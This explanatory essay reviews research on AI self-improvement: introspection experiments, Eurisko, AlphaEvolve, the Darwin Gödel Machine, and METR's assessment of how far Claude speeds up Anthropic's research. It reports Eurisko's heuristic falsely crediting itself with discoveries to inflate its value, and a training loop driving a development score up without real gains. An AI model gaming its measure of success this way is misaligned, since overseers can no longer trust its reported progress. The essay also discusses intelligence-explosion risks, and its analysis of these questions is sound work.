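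Even with both assumptions, the theorem shows only that the system needs design knowledge, not that it must know what its changes will do.

The analogy with von Neumann is even looser. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a measure of complexity that could be used to locate the threshold for a language model. Reproduction was the hard part for von Neumann's machine, but it is trivial for software.

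### Experiments on introspection in language models

When a chatbot says that it is unsure of an answer, it may be reporting an internal state or repeating what people write in such situations. To try to separate the two, Anthropic researchers in 2025 planted a concept directly in a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. Since the concept was not in the prompt, the model couldn't identify it just by reading the conversation. Zhang and colleagues, who review this work by Lindsey alongside other experiments, report that the models' awareness of their internal concepts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the layer of the network involved. These results are evidence that models have some access to their internal states, but they don't show that an AI could rely on that access when deciding how to change itself.

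Other researchers have asked whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider could. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in new situations and a second model to predict what the first would do. The first model did better, which suggests that it was using information the second didn't have. Song and colleagues compared 21 models' statements about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences, and found that a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a similar model's. In a separate study, models could estimate their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random their output is, but they were just as good at estimating another model's.

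The results conflict partly because the tasks differ. A model might have special access to what it is about to do but not to its grammatical judgements. Song and colleagues propose a sensible standard for all such tests, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states in a way that is more reliable, or takes fewer resources, than observing them from outside.

Where models have access to their own internal activity, it seems to be narrow. Li and colleagues found that models can monitor this activity along only a small fraction of the dimensions in which it varies. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect planted activity, but the models still couldn't resist its influence. On the other hand, Betley and colleagues found that models that had learned risky preferences in further training could describe them accurately. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic also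 reported an internal "J-space" that a model uses to monitor itself and to reason in several steps before it answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as quasi-introspection, meaning self-knowledge that is fragmentary, approximate and confined to particular areas. That description is fair, but it rests on an extremely high standard, since complete introspection in their sense requires a system to simulate its own operation. No human can do that either, yet people have built and improved AI.

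They suggest two reasons why the gap may persist. A model can't read its weights as it reads a document, because they are far larger than the amount of text it can take in at once. One pass through the network also allows only a limited depth of computation. The model can reason at greater length by writing out its steps, but it is then working on its words rather than its weights. These limits apply to a model on its own. An agent with access to its files could study the weights with software, as human engineers do, and gain mechanistic knowledge without introspection.

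The experiments are therefore rather weak evidence about the second condition. They test whether a model can detect its own states, but to design a successor, an AI would mostly need knowledge of how models of that kind work.

### The case that self-understanding is necessary

Zhang and colleagues argue that three failures occur because a system lacks a faithful model of how it works: it can't trust its future reasoning, can't tell which changes are improvements, and stops improving after a few rounds. But a better self-model wouldn't fix the first two. Weaver's machine M can't trust its assistant's reasoning despite having perfect knowledge of it. The check in Moser and colleagues' proof has the candidate's complete code and still gives the wrong result.

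The remaining point, that self-improvement tends to stall, has a rival explanation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that systems improve themselves more when their work is checked more reliably. They do best with a formal proof checker and worst when they judge their own work. Without outside feedback, models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. On this account, they lack a reliable check on their work, which a program can provide without any information about how the model works.

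A better argument that self-understanding is necessary is that trial and error is slow. Suppose an AI has 1,000 ideas for training its successor, a full test of each takes three months, and it can run ten tests at once. Testing them all would take 25 years. If it understood its own workings well enough to pick the ten most promising, it would be done in three months. This advantage increases as models grow and tests require more computing power.

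Some results also come too late to be useful. The most important fact about a successor is how well it will design the next one, and the direct way to find out is to let it try. But fully testing its long-run value would take many generations, which is Schmidhuber's problem of the test that uses up a lifetime. Short tests can be misleading, as Moser and colleagues' series of changes shows. The AI would have grounds to expect a change to keep working only if it had some understanding of why the change works.

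According to this argument, an AI could improve itself without self-understanding, but the improvement would not be both rapid and lasting. This matters because an intelligence explosion has to be rapid. But an AI could also shorten a list of 1,000 ideas by trying them on a small model first, as engineers usually do, if small experiments predict large ones well.

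## Eurisko, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: improvement by trial and test

Evolution produced the human brain with no understanding of how brains work. Random mutations made variants, and the variants that did well left more offspring. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains language models, needs no understanding either. Developers have used it to build better and better models that they can't fully explain. An AI might improve itself in the same way, without meeting the second condition, self-understanding.

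Gradient descent only works on numbers that can change by tiny amounts. Deleting a line of code is not a tiny change, so an AI that rewrites its own program has to work more like evolution, by making variants, testing them and keeping the best. Programmers first tried this decades ago.

### Eurisko

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It started with simple ideas about sets and roughly 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new ideas. One heuristic was to take an operation on two things and see what happens when both are the same, which turns multiplication into squaring. Another was to look at extreme cases, and AM arrived at the primes by looking at numbers with very few divisors. After that it found little of interest, because its heuristics suited sets better than numbers and it couldn't write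 new ones.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could alter its own heuristics. It stored each heuristic as a set of labelled entries, such as when the rule applies, what it does and how valuable it has been. Mathematical concepts had the same format, so a heuristic that could alter a concept could also alter another heuristic. Eurisko tried out the altered rules and used the results to adjust their values. In Yampolskiy's terms, it was an attempt at the top level because it revised its own method of making improvements.

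Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. The program simulated battles between designs overnight, and Lenat discarded the poor results in the morning. Its fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%.

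Eurisko also provided an early example of a program gaming its own measure of success. One new heuristic rose to almost the highest possible value, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why both programs stalled. AM wrote its concepts as short Lisp programs, in which a small change often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. As these Lisp programs grew longer, most changes produced nonsense. John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes a long line of learning programs that "run out of steam" at a disappointingly low level, and says that AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. He argues that such programs stall because each structure they build gives them more to work with but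 also enlarges the space they have to search next.

For example, suppose a useful improvement requires changing three instructions at once, and each instruction has 50 possible replacements. A program of 10 instructions has 15 million such variants. A program of 100 instructions has about 20 billion, over 1,300 times as many. Unless the number of good variants grows as fast, a random change is less likely to help a longer program.

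Some researchers concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit. Hall accepted in 2007 that the experiments up to then supported them, but pointed out that evolution faces the same problem and "should have run out of steam" with single-celled life. Something must have kept evolution's search manageable as organisms became more complex, and Hall suggested that programmers could copy the technique if they discovered it.

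He also called automatic programming one of AI's least developed fields, and expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming has become one of the things AI does best. This weakens the argument based on Eurisko's failure, because a language model that has learned from a lot of code doesn't have to change a program at random.

### AlphaEvolve

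Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system that combines language models with an evolutionary search. It works as follows:

1. A user describes the problem and supplies a starting program, which can be a crude one, and an evaluator, which is a program that runs each candidate and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a more powerful one supplies fewer but better ones.
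4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the best correct ones join the database.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2.

The cycle allows improvements to build on one another. For example, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a procedure for finding ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). This led to a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than the best method previously known for such matrices, which dated from 1969. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

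Some of the results fed back into AI development. A new rule for assigning tasks to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for one kernel, a small program that does a core calculation on a chip. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

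The loop is weak, though. If making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cut training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5%. A shorter training run also doesn't by itself make Gemini better at proposing changes, although Google could use the saved time to train a better model.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, reports that the company was routinely using the system to design its next AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for managing a cache (a store of recently used data) in two days, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, still quotes the earlier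 figure of 1%. These published results show that the tool is useful in many places, but not whether each round of savings is larger than the last.

People still do much of the work in step 1. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing its output.

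### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program the user supplies. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises its own code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this system tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The system tests every new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.

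After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model stayed fixed, so all the gains came from the harness. The agents gave themselves finer control over editing files, made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose the best one.

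Zhang, Hu and colleagues also moved the evolved harnesses to other models and tests.

| Harness and test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench harness, same test and model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench harness with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench harness with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench harness, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
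| Polyglot harness, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains carried over in every case, so the agents had not merely adapted to the quirks of one test. But their size varied widely, and the harness from Polyglot helped only a little on SWE-bench.

The improved agents also seem to have been better than the original at making improvements. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, instead of each agent changing itself, progress tapered off quickly. This is some evidence that the improvements compounded, though only over 80 rounds and within one narrow kind of work.

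The Darwin Gödel Machine had a limited form of self-understanding. Its agents could read their own harness and the record of their failures, which gave them design knowledge, but they had no information about how the model's weights produced its answers. They didn't need it because they never changed the weights. They also couldn't change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a fast loop that changes the harness from a slower one that retrains the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran only the fast loop, so the fixed model limited what it could achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that if work is scored from 0 to 1 and starts at V₀, the total expected improvement from repeated revision can't exceed 1 − V₀. Work that starts at 0.2 can gain at most 0.8, however many rounds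 it goes through, so the gains must eventually shrink. But this is true of any score with a maximum, and ability might keep rising after a test has stopped measuring it.

### Successors in 2026

Zhang, Hu and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because of the cost. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a system, A-Evolve-Training, that has since done part of this. For several weeks, it ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-weight model without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and selected which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came 8th out of roughly 4,000. People had chosen the objective and the range of changes it could make.

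Other successors make more of the improver editable. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the part of the program that writes new agents can also rewrite itself. Liu and colleagues report two comparisons in which old and new improvers began from the same starting point.

The first involved MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises its own policies for changing data, harness and model. In its second round of improvement, it gained 7.2 points with a revised improver and 4.9 without the revision. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The revised improver was better, although these figures leave out the resources used to revise it. In both cases, the gain fell with each further round. If the revised improver had gained 7.2 points in every round, its total would have been 36 instead of 26.2.

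In the other comparison, researchers took a new research agent produced by AIDE² and tested it as an improver against the agent that had produced it. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, which is no real difference. So an AI can produce a better improver by trial and test, but not reliably, and the one clear success still had diminishing returns.

Such comparisons remain rare. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI that controls robots and simulated bodies, found that most of the systems it reviewed improve themselves but few change the process that produces the improvements.

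### Relying on a score

All of these systems depend on a measure from outside the loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. When they were given a single outside check in the third round, they began to make progress again.

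An outside score can also be misleading, even if nothing is trying to game it. During its Polyglot run, the Darwin Gödel Machine judged its agents on at most 50 tasks, and the best one scored 38.0%. The same agent scored 30.7% on the full test. With 50 tasks, luck typically moves the score of an agent that good by six or seven points, and a system that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one. The agent did improve, but the improvement looked about 45% larger than it was on the score that guided the search.

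If the measure leaves something out, repeated selection can make the system worse. For example, an agent might be able to solve all 20 tasks in a test, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so it scores 0. A variant solves one task quickly but can no longer solve another at all. It scores 1, so the system keeps it. After ten such steps, the agent scores 10 but can solve only 10 of the 20 tasks. Moser and colleagues, who prove that this pattern is possible, recommend keeping the usual test short for speed but occasionally repeating it with a longer time limit.

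A-Evolve-Training ran into a similar problem. Partway through, its changes were pushing its development score to record highs without improving its results on the external measure. The system detected this and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a change. The result is encouraging because it shows that a loop can correct a faulty measure without human help. But the system needed a second, independent measure to find the fault, and people had supplied both measures.

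A test also becomes uninformative once every new agent passes it, because it can't show which agent is best. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that checks for this. When the gains per unit of new training data stay below a threshold for several rounds, the loop examines the model's errors more closely, then moves to harder examples and finally to related tasks. Progress that seems to have stopped may therefore resume with a better test.

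### Loss of variety and model collapse

A search that keeps only the best candidate can get stuck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench descended from two agents, at rounds 4 and 56, that had scored worse than their parents. A system that discarded every such agent would have lost that lineage. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest version, one bad change made all later improvements harder.

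AlphaEvolve deals with the same problem by keeping its candidates varied. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can evolve several populations separately, or balance high scores against variety in features such as length and complexity.

Training loops lose variety in a different way. In some, a model that sets its own problems tends to settle on the narrow range that earns the most reward. A more serious form is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of what people wrote. Suppose a model mentions some unusual fact in one of every thousand documents it writes, on average, and a new model learns from 1,000 of those documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If so, the new model can't learn it or pass it on, and each later generation may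 lose more.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reviews experiments by Shumailov and colleagues that showed the effect, and an argument by Zenil that models must decline if the share of information from outside shrinks towards zero. Others have avoided collapse by mixing in real data or filtering the model's output. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, shows that a model with a fixed supply of human text can write further text that makes its basic training more effective, without help from an existing chatbot model.

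These findings are compatible. A model trained repeatedly on only its own writing seems to deteriorate, but companies can also train it on new human text and the results of experiments and program tests. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough to prevent the deterioration.

### How often the loops level off

Self-improvement loops normally seem to level off, though nobody seems to have counted how many do. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers covered in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concern improvement against a fixed outside measure, which the survey says converges. It also concludes that training loops collapse unless engineers prevent it. In one series of experiments, the share of coding problems a model solved at the first attempt rose and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward was a genuine pass-or-fail test.

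More computation doesn't easily overcome this. In a comparison of 34 methods that use extra computation to try to improve a model's answers, such as debate and repeated revision, the largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 percentage points, and it took about 20 times as much computing power.

Published results may understate how well these methods work, because companies disclose little about their most advanced systems. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an interview that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave to the Financial Times in November. Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with much of the quality and speed of the Gemini 4 releases, four of which came out in about five weeks. AI systems now help to design, tune and debug their successors and generate training data for them. The interview shows that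 a leading company no longer regards these methods as experimental. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and a quick series of releases doesn't show that one round of improvement makes the next larger.

### Replacing understanding with tests

Self-improvement doesn't require complete self-understanding, because trial and test can improve systems that don't understand how their own abilities arise. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without any information about its model's weights, and A-Evolve-Training improved a model's weights without anyone having to explain them.

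Some knowledge still helps in deciding what to try. In a test called SkillsBench, instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions that the models wrote themselves brought no measurable gain. The models could produce plausible changes, but not necessarily good ones. Testing can identify the good ones if the tests are quick, as they were for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tried 80 versions on SWE-bench in about two weeks.

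A system can run fewer tests if it predicts their results. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a research loop in which a model ranks the proposed changes and tests only the most promising one. It finds that as such loops accumulate successes, the model's judgement of what to try next becomes more confident but less reliable. To correct this, the paper proposes a record of past attempts in which the model looks up similar cases. This method requires no theory of why a change works, but it offers less guidance on changes unlike any tried before.

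The greater difficulty is deciding what to measure. An intelligence explosion depends on AI getting better at AI research, which is harder to recognise than a faster kernel. Coding scores are only a rough substitute for measuring research ability, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's results showed. Current models are also poor judges of research. In SoundnessBench, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated, and were consistently too optimistic.

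An AI could try to improve its evaluator along with itself, as several systems from 2026 do, but the new evaluator also needs checking. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the trusted examples that anchored an evolving measure of success. The result showed that agents can improve at their tasks even when the measure is not valid.

So trial and test mostly moves the difficulty from self-understanding to evaluation. Evaluation is easiest for work such as speeding up code, where a program can check the result in minutes. It is hardest when judging whether a successor will be a better researcher over months or years, and some self-understanding would still be a large advantage there.

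## Anthropic's use of Claude to speed up its own research

Staff at an AI company write code, run experiments, train models for weeks or months and decide what to try next. AI helps with some of these tasks much more than others, so no single score can summarize the work. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of this work its own model, Claude, now does, and in 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examine its private data. Because Claude is helping to build its successor, these records can be used to test whether self-improvement succeeds in practice.

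### Anthropic's figures

| Measure | Starting point | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | The 2024 level | 8 times that level, second quarter of 2026 |
| Research staff's output, by their own estimate | Output without any AI | About 4 times as much, March 2026 |
| Research and development work that Claude led | Under 1%, February 2026 | About 26%, August 2026 |

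Merged code is code that has joined the company's main codebase, so the first two rows leave out abandoned attempts. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because some of the remaining code also came from machines. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The eightfold rise is less reliable, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines regardless of quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

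The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have on the same projects without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made them 3 times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. People can be much faster at tasks that matter little, such as making an extra chart that nobody would have made by hand.

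The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator then rated the tasks on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI does the task without needing a person, and Claude did not reach that level in any of the work.

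A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may look more sudden than the underlying change. If many kinds of work were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to level 4 at about the same time. Claude also judged its own contribution. If it overrated that contribution, 26% is too high, but its share would still have risen as long as it overrated both months by about the same amount.

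### From more code to faster progress

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which the team spends five writing code, two reviewing it and three waiting for a training run. Claude then makes the coding eight times as fast.

| Step | Before | With faster coding | If coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 5 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Reviewing code | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
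| Training run | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Total | 10 weeks | 5.6 weeks | 5 weeks |

The whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast, and faster coding alone could at most double its original speed. Even if coding and review took no time, the three-week training run would limit the project to 3.3 times its original speed.

As Anthropic's staff merged more code, human review became a bottleneck. They also now have more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Claude reviews every proposed code change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. So AI can ease a bottleneck that it helped create, but the next slowest step then limits the team's progress.

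Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and each hour of other work needs an hour's worth of code. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could at most spend the whole day on other work, which would double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that other work therefore can't have limited them this strictly, provided that the new code is as useful as the old.

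Kwa's calculation, which appeared in a July note from METR (2026), uses a standard economic formula in which more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. If code output rises by a factor M, and coding used to take up a share β of the researcher's time, total research output rises by

M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

All the formulas Kwa tried gave a gain of more than 2, without assuming any speed-up outside coding. But others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and the result is sensitive to code quality. If half of the new code were padding, M would be 4 and the gain would be 2. A reader of Kwa's post also suggested that a team that can produce code more easily might test more ideas but find good ones only about as often as before.

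A researcher who produces 2.8 times as much doesn't make AI progress 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold one reported in the staff poll, doubling progress would take a fortyfold uplift, which Redwood finds hard to believe. Redwood also doubts that employees really were four times as productive. With such large disagreements about each step, nobody can work out the rate of progress from the amount of code, so it has to be measured more directly.

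### METR's reviews of the risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. METR agreed with the conclusion partly because of later tests of the model and the absence of public reports that it had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report depends heavily on evidence outsiders can't see, such as Anthropic's internal tests of AI research.

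METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate AI research before automating it completely. A company that watches only for full automation might find that its models never reach level 5 on anything, and miss that it is improving them twice as fast.

*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic was saying AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below 2x, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less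 than two". METR was right to object, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

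### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR published that review on 5 November with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw performance data for Anthropic's unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

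METR's published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. METR compared how quickly the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how quickly they have risen since.

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
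| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR says the lower result of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

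The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from the released models alone, one could argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump when Mythos arrived. Adding the latest internal models makes that argument harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the initial rise in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this judgement.

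The two numbers together give a rough estimate of AI's effect. If speed rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI added 0.72. Without that contribution, the speed would be about 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Replacing 1.9 with METR's 1.3 or 3 gives about 1.2 or 2.1. The full effect may be somewhat larger, because staff were already using some AI in the earlier period.

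METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would be especially useful for judging whether the speed-up will continue.

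The public can check only part of the case for METR's conclusion, and METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Midway through the study, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

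METR did at least publish a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's own public statement in August. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, but less than a study whose data anyone could reanalyse.

### The warning of September 2026

Some prominent researchers think the automation already under way could lead to an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, joined OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others in a white paper on the subject. Olson (2026) describes their reasoning in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI already do a sizeable share of the engineering and a growing share of the research. Once they reach expert level at research and development, a developer could run an AI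 workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one scenario, a year's worth of advances would then take weeks.

The authors say an explosion is far from certain, and they list compute shortages, difficulties in automating the work, diminishing returns and long training runs as possible obstacles. They still want governments to have a clearer view of automated AI research and ways to slow or pause it, because once an explosion begins "the window for action may close". That is a reason to prepare even for an improbable explosion, so someone could agree with their proposals without sharing their expectations.

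Clark (2026) had gone further in May, writing in *Automating AI Research* that AI research "will be end-to-end automated" and calling this a reluctant view. Companies are preparing for it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired Lilian Weng to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, and that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. These decisions show what well-informed people expect, but some of those people also have money at stake.

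People still choose which problems to work on. In the article that Clark co-wrote, Anthropic argues that progress would continue to compound even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because each person could direct far more work. It says that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. But progress compounds only if the model that results from this work lets researchers direct still more projects, or direct them better. If Claude just lets a researcher direct ten projects instead of one, progress may become faster once and then stay at the new speed.

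Anthropic also offers some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choices 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. But in a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

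In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment supports the warning's claims about how much experimental work AI can do, and its critics' claims about who decides what the work is for.

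### Naam's and Salvaggio's objections

Ramez Naam and Eryk Salvaggio both deny that the existing speed-up is the start of an intelligence explosion. Naam estimates that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

Suppose a loop sustains itself if each gain leads to another equally large one. If the loop were only a fifth that strong, an initial gain of 10 points would lead to a further 2 points, then 0.4, then 0.08, and the total would never exceed 12.5. Anthropic would be right to say that AI was improving AI, but most of the progress would still come from outside the loop. On this view, even a large speed-up need not lead to an explosion.

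The best reply is that the loop may be getting stronger. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research and development in February and about a quarter by August. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

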